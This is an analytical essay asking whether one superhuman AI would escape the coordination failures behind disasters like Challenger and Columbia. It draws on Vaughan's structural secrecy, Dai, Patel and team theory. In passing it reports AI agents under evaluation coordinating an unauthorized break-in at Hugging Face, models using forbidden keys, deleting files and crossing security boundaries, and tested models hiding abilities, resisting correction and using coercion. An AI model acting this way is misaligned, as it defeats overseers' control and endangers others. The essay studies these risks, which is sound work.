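# Would a Single Superhuman Mind Escape the Coordination Failures of Human Organizations?

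## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers and critics of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe by accident, meaning one that neither the system nor the people running it intended. Some argue that a system skilled enough to do that much damage would also be skilled enough to foresee it. Others reply that institutions full of highly skilled people have caused disasters that nobody in them intended. The usual response is that institutions fail because their knowledge is divided among many people who don't always combine it, whereas a single superhuman mind would already have all of it.

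### The dispute

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued for the first of these views in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He discussed the standard stories about an AI that follows an instruction too literally, such as one that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, and called them "self-refuting". The stories require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains yet commits "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker argued that the ability to weigh conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and that engineers could therefore hardly build an intelligent AI that lacked it.

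This argument works well against the dam story but less well against some others. An AI could understand exactly what people want, notice that an action puts them in danger, and take it anyway because it is the quickest way to finish a job. To rule this out, a sceptic must also claim that skill brings caution. That is a claim about competent agents in general, but the only ones with a long record are human.

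The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed Pinker's point about testing more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a machine with important decisions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) then wrote, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI systems to be excellent at some things and poor at others. They still think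 companies can keep agents under control if they invest in doing so, but their concession weakens the argument from testing and puts more weight on the argument from competence.

The main evidence against the argument from competence is a set of disasters in expert institutions. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each to a type of damage that its engineers had seen on earlier flights and judged acceptable. Hardly anyone would call those engineers incompetent, so great skill does not rule out a fatal accident, at least when the skill belongs to an organization.

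The counter-reply depends on that last qualification. Unlike a single mind, NASA had contractors, managers, review boards and budgets, and one office might not understand what another did. The counter-reply holds that an AI with no departments, rival interests or filtered reports would escape these problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI-safety writer Wei Dai and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have each given reasons to expect AI systems to coordinate better than human groups do. The counter-reply succeeds only if division caused the institutional disasters and a superhuman AI would be undivided in the respect that mattered, and either condition could fail while the other held.

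### Coordination failure and structural secrecy

A coordination failure is a bad outcome that a group could have avoided if its parts had combined their knowledge or actions. For example, a ship strikes a rock that the lookout saw but the helmsman never heard about. If nobody aboard knew about the rock, the collision is not a coordination failure. Nor is it a coordination failure when a surgeon has every test result and misjudges them.

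A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine one person with all the group's skills and information, and ask whether that person would have avoided the disaster. If so, the division of skills and information among people was to blame, and a single mind would have done better. If that person would probably have made the same mistake, the cause lies elsewhere, such as in a bad assumption or pressure to finish on time, and a single mind might make the mistake too.

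The most useful term for what goes wrong inside organizations is structural secrecy. It comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book on the Challenger accident and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia. In *System Effects*, a 2005 chapter comparing the two accidents, she defines it as the way an organization's structure, and some members' reliance on others for information, "obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". She contrasts this with individual secrecy, the familiar explanation that somebody kept bad news from the top. By her account, that explanation doesn't fit NASA, because "everyone at the agency knew about the two problems and their histories."

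The facts about the damage did reach senior reviewers, along with the project groups' judgment of it. The reviewers depended on those groups for engineering analysis, so when a group found a defect safe to fly with, the next level up based its own assessment on that conclusion and its supporting evidence. Nobody had to hide anything for the reviewers to misjudge how serious the problem was.

Summaries of Vaughan's work often describe something simpler. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short notice of her book on an American patient-safety website, gives as one cause the scattering of knowledge across silos, made worse by secrecy within them. If NASA's trouble was silos, a mind without silos would clearly avoid it. If everyone had the facts and shared a wrong judgment about them, gathering the facts in one mind would not obviously have helped. It might have helped somewhat,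 since a single mind would do its own analysis instead of having to accept another office's. But it could also have accepted its own earlier analysis, much as the upper levels accepted the project groups'.

### Three kinds of unity

People who describe a future AI as "unified" may mean any of three properties. Unity of values means all parts of the system aim for the same outcome. Unity of knowledge means every part that needs what another part knows can get it and does use it. Unity of decision means one process weighs all the considerations and makes the choice.

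A family can easily have the first without the second. Two parents are looking after a feverish child, and the doctor has allowed one dose of medicine that evening. The mother gives it at six and leaves for a night shift. The father gets home at half past six, finds the child hot, and gives another dose. The child gets double the medicine even though the parents want the same thing and have no rivalry or wish to mislead each other.

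A note on the fridge would have prevented this, so a lack of shared knowledge is sometimes easy to fix. Shared knowledge doesn't supply unity of decision, though. If both parents know that school ends at three and both are free, each may assume the other is going and leave the child waiting at the gate. Unity of decision can also exist without the other two, as when a general decides everything alone using reports from officers who are angling for promotion. The general may then know less than the sergeants.

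Arguments about AI often establish one kind of unity and then assume another. If a developer trained every copy of a model to pursue the same ends, the copies would have unity of values. That would remove much of the trouble in human organizations, such as office politics, concealment, and people protecting their own budgets. But a discovery by one copy might still not reach the copy that needs it, as the example of the two parents shows. Human organizations usually fall short on all three kinds of unity at once, so it is hard to tell from their accidents which shortfall caused them.

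The distinction also affects the "used by" in the definition of unity of knowledge. A warning in a shared archive is available to everyone, but if nobody opens the file at the right moment, the organization lacks unity of knowledge as defined here.

### What "one AI" refers to

The AI systems behind today's chatbots and agents are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers or more, known as weights. Training sets the weights, which store what the model has learned, including languages, facts, how to write a program and how to respond to a request. After training, the developer normally leaves the weights fixed and can copy them like any other file, so every copy starts with the same skills and general knowledge.

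An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. The context is the text the instance is working from: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it has opened, and its own earlier output. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can use at once. In the largest models it holds hundreds of thousands of words, which is ample for one task but a tiny fraction of a large organization's records.

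An AI agent is a model together with an ordinary program that lets it act. The cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The program passes the model a task and a list of things it can do, such as opening files or running commands.
2. The model writes out a next step, for example a command to search a folder.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and writes another step, and so on until the task is done or someone stops it.

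On a long job, a model's context fills up. A common solution is to have the model write a summary, drop the older text, and continue from the summary. Another is to have it keep notes in files that it can reopen later. Developers often call these arrangements "memory", but they work more like a notebook, because the agent can no longer see whatever it left out. If an agent comes across an odd warning in its first hour and leaves it out of the summary, by the fifth hour it knows no more about the warning than a colleague who never saw it. So even a single agent can fall short of unity of knowledge between one part of its job and another.

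Agents also divide work. A subagent is an instance that does part of another instance's task and reports back. The lead instance writes a description of the subtask, and the program starts a fresh instance whose context may contain little else. The subagent might read fifty files and return one paragraph, and the lead bases its decision on that paragraph. This broadly resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where an upper level depended on a lower one for its analysis, except that here both levels may run on identical weights and neither has a career to protect. Experiments can settle whether the resemblance goes deeper, at least for current models.

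The phrase "one AI" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean one set of weights, but a popular model may be running as thousands of instances at any moment, most of which have no contact with one another. Every instance has the knowledge in the weights, but none has access to what the others are reading unless somebody has built a channel between them. The knowledge that organizations lose is mostly of this second, local kind. NASA's engineers had studied much the same physics, and that shared knowledge was sound. The trouble lay in what particular people concluded about the damage on particular flights.

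Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that instances behave alike. The same model acts differently under different instructions, and it usually chooses its words with some randomness, so two instances with the same starting text can write different things and then have different contexts to work from.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that "one AI" can mean very different things. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out jointly with the AI evaluation organization METR, OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she first supposed a few agents had escaped separately, or perhaps that one agent had started several subagents. The investigators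 instead found 1,200 separate agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, 700 of which had worked together on the attack. More than one OpenAI model took part, so the agents did not all share a single set of weights. A newspaper could reasonably have reported that "an AI" hacked a company, even though the attacker was closer to a mid-sized firm.

### Superhuman skill and reckless agents

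"Superhuman" also has several senses. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people do, a collective superintelligence gets its power from many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks thoughts that people could not. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses these forms to ask whether corporations are already superintelligent. Corporations come nearest to the collective form. They can design every part of a smartphone because that job splits into pieces that individual people can handle. But they can't write an operating system in a minute, however many people they hire, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

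A collective superintelligence is a group by definition, so being superhuman is no reason to think it would be free of coordination failures. A speed superintelligence has a better chance of avoiding them. Working a thousand times faster than a person, it could do in sequence what a company splits among a large staff, so it would have less need to delegate, though it would still have to keep track of all that work. A mind with superhuman quality of thought could have any number of parts.

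The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that nobody should build superintelligence, uses a more demanding standard. *The Problem* defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Those capacities presumably include judging risks and passing on information to those who need it, so it is close to true by definition that such a system would handle a given dangerous task more safely than NASA would. It could still have accidents, since it might also attempt far more dangerous tasks, and far more of them.

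No mind far above human level in every respect exists to study. Current models are well ahead of people in some fields and unreliable in others. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that a system can outdo humans on advanced mathematics and still sometimes fail at problems for schoolchildren. All the available evidence about accidents therefore comes from people, their institutions, and these uneven models. Anyone who extends this evidence to such a mind has to explain why a given cause of failure would persist or vanish as skill increased.

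A misaligned AI acts against what its developers or users intend, and in the most familiar catastrophe stories it does so to gain power. A reckless misaligned agent does not seek power, but it might cause an accident because it takes grave risks with others' safety to finish its task. It may lack judgment, as does the model described in *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor's model, however, does seek power, and it is good enough at hacking to do real harm but too poor a judge of plans to see that it has no chance of succeeding.

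AI models already act recklessly on a small scale. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this "overeagerness". The essay's evidence is modest, since its writer had met the problem only occasionally and relied partly on reports from others. There is even less evidence that models have lasting hostile aims. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that studies have not shown deployed models to have durable objectives incompatible with human safety. In staged tests, however, models have hidden their abilities, resisted correction and used coercion under pressure.

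Reckless AI agents are the difficult case for anyone who trusts competence to prevent accidents. If an AI harms people while seizing power, it is using its skill as it intends, and nobody would call the harm an accident. But if a highly skilled AI harms people while trying to finish an ordinary job, it has either misjudged a danger or disregarded it. This can happen when one instance of the AI notices the danger and a different instance acts.

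## The argument that one mind would avoid coordination failure

The case for expecting one AI to coordinate better than a company or a space agency comes from several writers, most of whom were thinking about economics. Put together, their reasoning has five steps:

1. Much of what goes wrong in human organizations goes wrong because members want different things, and so hide, slant or ignore information.
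2. The parts or copies of one AI can all want the same thing.
3. Parts that want the same thing have no reason to mislead one another.
4. Information can pass between them cheaply and with little loss.
5. So the whole system can act on whatever any part of it knows.

The argument can work even if its steps don't hold perfectly. An AI that lost some information between its parts, but far less than NASA did, might still avoid some of the disasters NASA suffered. However, each writer supports only some of the steps, and the claim that information would move freely has the least support.

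### Parts with no interests of their own

Economists call the main trouble behind step 1 the principal-agent problem. One person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Suppose a homeowner pays a builder a fixed price to repair a chimney, and the builder notices a crack in the beam beneath it. Mentioning the crack would delay the job, and the owner will never climb up to look, so the builder keeps quiet. The builder's silence depends on both the difference in interests and the difference in knowledge. A builder who cared about the house as much as the owner does would mention the crack, and an owner who could see it wouldn't depend on the builder's honesty.

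Firms spend a lot on this problem, through audits, inspections, bonuses and managers who watch other managers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom says it is one of the things that limit the growth of projects run by humans. He argues that an AI's modules need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system, though he doesn't claim that they couldn't, and he expects an AI to avoid much of this inefficiency but not all of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, lists two related advantages that Bostrom gives digital minds. Copying could give them the same goals, and some kinds could share memories.

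In an earlier paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) discussed how copies would come to share values and keep them. The copies are emulations, programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An emulation would inherit human wishes, so Shulman couldn't simply assume the copies would be loyal. In his scheme, the operators save an emulation's state and test copies of it exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of the software, until they know its loyalties. They then run as many copies as the work requires. After a short time, before experience can change what a copy values, they delete it and start a fresh one from the saved state. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members are willing to accept this for the group's sake.

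The deletions would be unnecessary if copies reliably kept the same values, so even this optimistic scheme assumes that copies drift. Deleting a copy also erases anything it learned but didn't record, such as which pump in a chemical plant sounds wrong. Shulman allows operators to save a new state once a copy has learned what a job requires, but then copies in different jobs start from different states, and somebody has to merge those states or choose between them.

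The economist Robin Hanson raised the same difficulty in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks, and that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also doubted that a mind's values sit in one small file that designers could hold constant while everything else learns. If values are mixed up with the rest of the mind, parts that adapt to local conditions may change their values as well, and detecting this could take considerable effort. He noted that close agreement on values is common within an organism or a team but much rarer across a species or a nation. This pattern is weaker evidence about AI than about emulations, since a developer has more direct control over what a model learns than a nation has over what its citizens learn.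 Hanson granted that copies of one intensively trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the case to any mind that runs on a computer. He started from economist Mancur Olson's finding that large groups of selfish, rational people struggle to secure even benefits they would all share. Each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each does better by leaving the work to the others. Minds that lacked self-interest would not be tempted to do this. Sotala also saw a separate advantage in communication. People misunderstand one another partly because they attach the same words to different concepts, and copies of one mind would attach them to much the same concepts. He warned that both advantages depend on how easy it turns out to be to understand and modify digital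 minds.

### Dai and Shah on what shared values leave unsolved

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI that imitates no particular person. A larger company can spread its fixed costs over more sales, yet companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Dai argues that this is because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, until it cancels the gains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would change this. If every worker in a company were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would shed almost all its internal coordination costs and could grow much larger. Considering output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

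The coordination costs listed in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* all come from differences in values. They include auditing, trades that fall through because one side knows more than the other, and the principal-agent problem. Dai treats them as almost all of a company's coordination costs but doesn't argue that the rest are small.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments. He found the argument compelling for human-level AGIs that do what their overseers intend, but noted that eliminating principal-agent problems would still leave the problems caused by "information asymmetry".

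At first Dai and Shah meant different things by "asymmetric information". Dai explained that in economics, it causes harm when people with different values can't trust each other's answers. A monopolist who knew what each customer would pay could charge everyone a penny less than that and sell to them all. But customers have reason to understate the figure, so the monopolist sets one price, and some people go without a product that they value at more than it costs to make. Copies of one AGI would have the same or nearly the same values, so they could simply ask each other. Shah meant that different copies know different things, and that moving the knowledge around takes effort. Dai thought this was "a much smaller cost".

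Shah wasn't sure that principal-agent problems caused these failures. When he worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too big and complicated for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from his employer. He suggested that even perfectly loyal staff might work most efficiently without knowing the full plan, because explaining it to everyone could take so much effort. He added that the parts of a system may also differ in what they are good at. Much of the case for blaming principal-agent problems came from *Moral Mazes*, a sociologist's study of corporate managers, and Shah didn't know how far to believe it.

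Dai answered with Hanson's idea that a company can run each division almost as a separate firm, while the chief executive looks for the rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Loyal divisions could, for example, charge one another efficient prices instead of the highest prices they could get. Merging companies would then bring a gain even if nobody understood the whole plan. Dai concluded that information costs would not stop a single AGI from being the most efficient way to run an economy. Dai also cited Hanson's list of ways firms waste money, most of which seemed to stem from differing values.

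Shah replied that divisions of one company survive or fail together, which removes a useful test of how well each does its job, though he guessed that the effect was small. He wrote that he was "more convinced now that principal-agent issues are significantly larger than other issues". Dai then said that a company could still keep separate accounts for each division and close the ones that lost money, and Shah agreed that this was a good point. He had assumed that each division would become a monopoly with no alternative supplier, but he wasn't sure that it would.

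Dai ended by admitting a doubt. Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", because many other factors affect coordination. Dai couldn't find where Hanson named these factors, and Hanson hadn't answered when Dai asked. Hanson's reply to Shulman, where the sentence appears, doesn't name them either.

Shah's concession seems reasonable as a judgement about company size, though the evidence on both sides was thin. But Dai's best reply depends on giving up shared knowledge. A company of nearly independent divisions saves money because it doesn't tell everyone everything. Suppose one division learns that a solvent eats through a certain seal while another is fitting that seal to solvent tanks. The two divisions want the same thing, but the arrangement that makes them efficient also keeps each from learning what the other knows. The chief executive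 might make the connection, but only if they thought to look for it.

*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes some causes of coordination failure that Hanson left out. People who would gladly cooperate may not know whom to talk to, may have no way of reaching them, or may use different terms and data formats. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, the army and the marines held different sides of the island with incompatible radios. According to the post, an officer who wanted to contact the other force had to find a payphone and go through Fort Bragg, in North Carolina. A dictator can settle some coordination problems by decree, such as where everybody should meet, but a decree can't help a biologist find out which economist has already solved her statistical problem.

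A commenter replied that distrust and conflicting aims often cause the missing communication. To the extent that this is true, giving everyone the same values would also enable some of that communication, though the army and the marines would still have had the wrong radios.

### Merging what the copies learn

Dai's argument required only that information costs be small. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagined a company that had almost eliminated them. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, called it casual speculation, and said he was 25% sure it roughly described how firms of AGIs would work.

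The essay's main example is an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The human Pichai sees filtered reports and dashboards and can't absorb the detail of every product. Copies of AI Sundar could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers and apply the same judgement to every product plan, code review and negotiation. Patel argues that every copy would pursue only the company's profit and would also have the judgement to see what matters most.

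Patel also imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. It might read their summaries, take in their latent representations (the numbers a model computes internally before it produces words), or have insights written directly into its weights. Patel writes that the result would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

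The methods on that list do not preserve information equally well. A summary drops whatever its writer thought unimportant, which is the weakness of the notes that agents keep on long jobs. Latent representations could carry much more between exact copies, but Patel expects the copies to be highly specialized, so they would no longer be exact. Hanson's worry about merging minds that have adapted to different work applies here too. Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may prefer to communicate in discrete units, like words, because a narrow channel makes the sender compress information into insight. That is sensible for most company business, but it also means that the sender decides what to leave out.

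Patel proposes addressing the problem of limited attention by spending more on computing. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, since a single overlooked risk could cost tens of billions. The central AI could then examine every technical system and simulate a thousand strategies before choosing one.

He also sees limits, because a firm that does all its planning internally can drift away from what its customers want and still needs profits and losses to correct it. The principal-agent problem would also get worse between the firm and outsiders. The firm's AIs would know everything about the business, while its shareholders would know roughly as little as they do today. The same would be true of regulators and people living near its factories, who also depend on what the firm chooses to tell them.

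### Hayek's planner

Patel's mega-Sundar is a modern version of the central planner that economists argued about in the 1930s and 1940s. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. Much of what matters is knowledge of particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. People often can't put this knowledge into words, and it changes so quickly that it would be out of date by the time it reached a planner. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

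Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether powerful AI undermines this reply. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Everyone first puts in effort, then bargains over the proceeds, and people work harder when the work strengthens their bargaining position. They use the model to study who should own the cafés.

Which ownership arrangement is better depends on two numbers. λ is how many times more valuable effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. α is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could still get alone if talks with headquarters broke down. If headquarters owns the cafés, λ multiplies the value of working with headquarters, but the managers lose their fallback. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average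 of what it adds across every order in which the parties might join. In a manager's incentive, what the manager and headquarters can produce as a pair has a weight of one sixth, and what the manager can produce alone has a weight of one half. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could keep a fifth of the value on their own, central direction would have to multiply the value of effort by more than 1.6. Headquarters always works harder when it owns the assets, so this condition is enough to make central ownership the better arrangement.

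The model represents Hayek's objection by assuming that a café is worth nothing without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that the manager can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the buildings, because it can't combine them without both managers' cooperation. Central ownership only takes away the managers' fallback, so the managers should own the cafés.

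According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI weakens the restriction by letting firms record and move local knowledge. Software digitizes archives, learns working habits from records of what experts do, and finds patterns that no employee had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now work it out from till data. The trend predates modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

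AI also increases the amount of information that one decision-maker can handle. Even if every fact reached headquarters, no human executive could think about them all. To represent this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig let headquarters process only K of its N local businesses. Central ownership is then sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α again at one fifth, centralization is worthwhile only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by about 1.2 when headquarters can process all the cafés, or by about 12 when it can process only ten. The threshold rises so steeply because a café that headquarters owns but does not process loses its fallback and gains no coordination. As AI pushes K towards N, centralization becomes easier to justify.

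Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several conditions that could still favour local decisions. Some knowledge may be hard to record, such as what a person picks up from a face or by touch. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and in radiology, one of their examples, dangerous errors matter most in the rare cases. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover or a trading program may have to act before a distant controller could respond. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, even for machines, so whoever is on the spot may need the authority to deal with a surprise. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may want one to. They expect these cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

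That may well be right about the economy. But an industrial accident is very often a rare situation that someone on site had to handle, so the exceptions could shrink to a tiny share of output and still include a large share of the disasters.

### A population of copies

Other writers doubt that advanced AI will resemble a single mind. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo points out that developers may train AIs in groups, and that even a developer who trained only one AGI would want to run many copies and let them share their results. The group might then achieve far more than any member could alone, just as humans came to dominate chimpanzees through culture accumulated by millions of people, which no single human could have done.

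Ngo contrasts a collective of AGIs with a single AGI whose modules were trained together to work as one system. The members of the collective might begin as identical copies, but they would cooperate because it suited them, and each might have large ambitions of its own. Like people, they would need norms for sharing information. Ngo expects the single AGI to work more efficiently, much as a human with a brain twice the usual size would be far more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. A collective could reorganize itself more easily. He thinks its members' differing goals would probably make it less single-minded, though competition between them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. He does not conclude which is safer in general.

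Ngo also questioned Dai's economic argument in the comments on the post. He guessed that differences in intelligence between AGIs would matter far more than differences in coordination costs, and he asked how anyone would know whether an AGI was trustworthy before giving it control of everything.

Another commenter doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and suggested testing a system by cutting every cable between two halves of it to see whether both keep pursuing goals. Patel's firm would look like many AIs by this test, since a copy of AI Sundar cut off from the others could keep managing its product for some time.

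Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single mind more firmly. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organizing many minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and they expect AI to follow the same course. They see many minds even inside one model. In an earlier study, they found that the text reasoning models write out before answering resembles an argument between several points of view, and that amplifying this conversation improved the models' accuracy. Evans and his co-authors want designers to build disagreement into AI systems, with AIs of different values auditing one another as the branches of a government do.

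The argument among voices in a model's reasoning supports their case less than it might seem to. These voices all appear in a single text, which the model can draw on as it continues, so they can disagree with the same facts available. People in an organization work separately, so those who disagree may also lack facts that their colleagues have. A single instance might therefore get some of the benefits of a committee without its communication problems, which is closer to Patel's picture than to theirs.

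The table shows how far each writer relies on the three kinds of unity.

| Writer | Unity of values | Unity of knowledge | Unity of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes, among the modules of one system | In part: some kinds of AI could share memories | No explicit claim |
| Shulman | Yes, through testing and frequent replacement | No | No: copies act separately with the same aims |
| Sotala | Yes, if designers can remove self-interest | Largely, among similar minds | Only if minds merge |
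| Dai | Yes, among copies | Incomplete, but at a small cost | Not required: divisions can run themselves |
| Patel | Yes | Yes, through merging | Yes, under a central AI |
| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | No: managers keep their own interests | Yes, as local knowledge becomes transferable | Yes, at headquarters |
| Ngo | No guarantee | Only what members tell one another | No |
| Evans and colleagues | No: they want differing values | No | No |

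Only Patel assumes all three, and his 25% applies to the picture as a whole.

### From efficiency to accidents

Some of this argument applies to accidents with little change. A builder who shared the owner's interests would report a cracked beam, so loyal copies would do better than staff who hid such defects. Central processing could also catch a danger that no local worker can see. If one pump in each of two hundred plants runs slightly hot, the staff at each plant may blame the weather, while a system that reads all the logs may notice that the hot pumps all came from the same factory.

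Concluding that such a system would avoid disasters in general requires several assumptions that the economic argument doesn't need. Losing one report in ten thousand barely reduces output, but the lost report may be the one that would have prevented an accident. So even if communication is easy on average, the particular warning has to arrive in time at the instance that is about to act, and that instance has to take it seriously.

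Somebody must also recognize the warning as a warning. Dai's copies can ask each other for whatever they need, but a copy has to know there is something to ask about, and the copy that answers can only report what it believes. An engineer who has judged some damage acceptable will honestly say it is acceptable. An organization could therefore solve the principal-agent problem completely and still have the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

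The shared aim must include the safety of other people, too. If copies all want to finish a job and care little about the risk to bystanders, none of them will object. Bostrom remarks that an AI would have no disgruntled employees whom a rival could bribe to inform on it. It would also have no employees who might warn a regulator. In Shulman's more extreme case, a nation of self-interested individuals would avoid a war that killed 90% of them, but a superorganism might regard the loss as no worse than deleting copies on an ordinary working day, because it could soon replace its members. To police treaties on dangerous technology, however, Shulman relies on inspectors with different loyalties. His teams contain copies from each rival power, and every member has its own means of alerting the world.

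The system must also catch its own mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Copies of one mind may be worse at this than four strangers, since a step that looks right to one copy will probably look right to the others. A very capable AI might make so few mistakes that it hardly needed a second opinion. That would be a reason to trust its competence, and it would apply equally to an AI whose parts never communicated.

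## Costs that remain when every part wants the same thing

Rohin Shah objected that loyal copies would still know different things, and Dai suggested calling the resulting problems coordination costs "unrelated to value differences". Economists have studied such costs since the 1950s, and computer scientists since the 1970s, in models where every member of a group wants the same outcome. These models leave out selfishness, deceit and office politics, so a loss that appears in them could also appear among copies of one AI.

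### Teams with a single goal

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed what they called the theory of teams. Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs, but who control different decisions and may have different information. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, set out the basic model:

1. The world is in some state x, and the members know how likely each state is.
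2. Each member i sees a signal yᵢ that depends on x, and different members may see different signals.
3. Each member chooses an action aᵢ by a rule that assigns an action to every signal.
4. Everyone receives the same payoff, ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ).

The team looks for the set of rules with the highest expected payoff, given who sees what. Repeating the calculation with information distributed differently shows how much that change is worth. The team should add communication only if the gain outweighs the resources it uses.

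Suppose two loyal operators run a chemical plant. One can see whether the reactor is hot, and the other whether the vent is blocked. Each condition occurs independently on one day in ten, and the plant explodes if both occur on the same day and nobody shuts it down. A shutdown costs 10 and an explosion costs 500. If the operators pool what they see, they shut down on one day in a hundred, at an average cost of 0.1 a day. If they can't talk, their best plan is for one of them, say the reactor operator, to shut the plant down on every hot day, which costs an average of 1 a day. The extra 0.9 comes entirely from divided knowledge, since both operators want the same thing.

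A conference every morning would be worth holding only if it cost less than 0.9. If the reactor operator instead telephones the other only on hot days, each call is worth making if it costs less than 9. Marschak and Radner analysed this arrangement, called management by exception. It saves most of the cost of communication, as long as the members know in advance which observations to call about.

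One result from team theory favours the single-mind argument. Giving any member better information never lowers the best payoff the team can reach, because the member can ignore it. People with conflicting interests, by contrast, can lose when someone else learns more. So if communication took no time or effort, and members could use everything they heard, a team could tell everyone everything.

Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee that a team finds its best plan. No member can improve the best plan by changing only their own rule, but the same can be true of a bad plan. Suppose two copies of an AI have access to a message board that neither uses. Posting is pointless if the other copy never reads the board, and reading is pointless if the other never posts. Both would do better if they changed together. A designer could fix this with one line of instructions, but only after someone notices the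 problem.

Garicano and Prat also describe a model by Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos, in which each member must adapt to local conditions while the others fit their own work around the result. Messages between members get through with probability p, and the sender never learns whether they did. The best policy is for each member to respond to only a fraction of any unexpected local change:

A / (A + C × m × (1 − p))

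Suppose that adapting to a local change matters as much as fitting together with colleagues' work, and that each member's task has to fit with four others. A member should then make 83% of the full response to the change when 95% of messages arrive, but only a third of it when half of them arrive. Colleagues who missed the message will assume that nothing has changed, so a large response would clash with their work. Even a perfectly loyal member should therefore partly disregard what it sees, which is right on average but could be disastrous when the local change is a serious warning.

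The survey also covers work by Prat on whether team members should see the world alike. A team whose actions need to match, such as an army, does best when its members see the same signals and make the same mistakes, while a team searching for something does better when equally able members make different mistakes. Looking for hidden dangers is a kind of search. If a reviewer approves one in ten dangerous plans, adding an equally able reviewer who errs independently cuts that to one in a hundred, but adding a copy that makes the same mistakes doesn't help.

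### Hierarchies and delay

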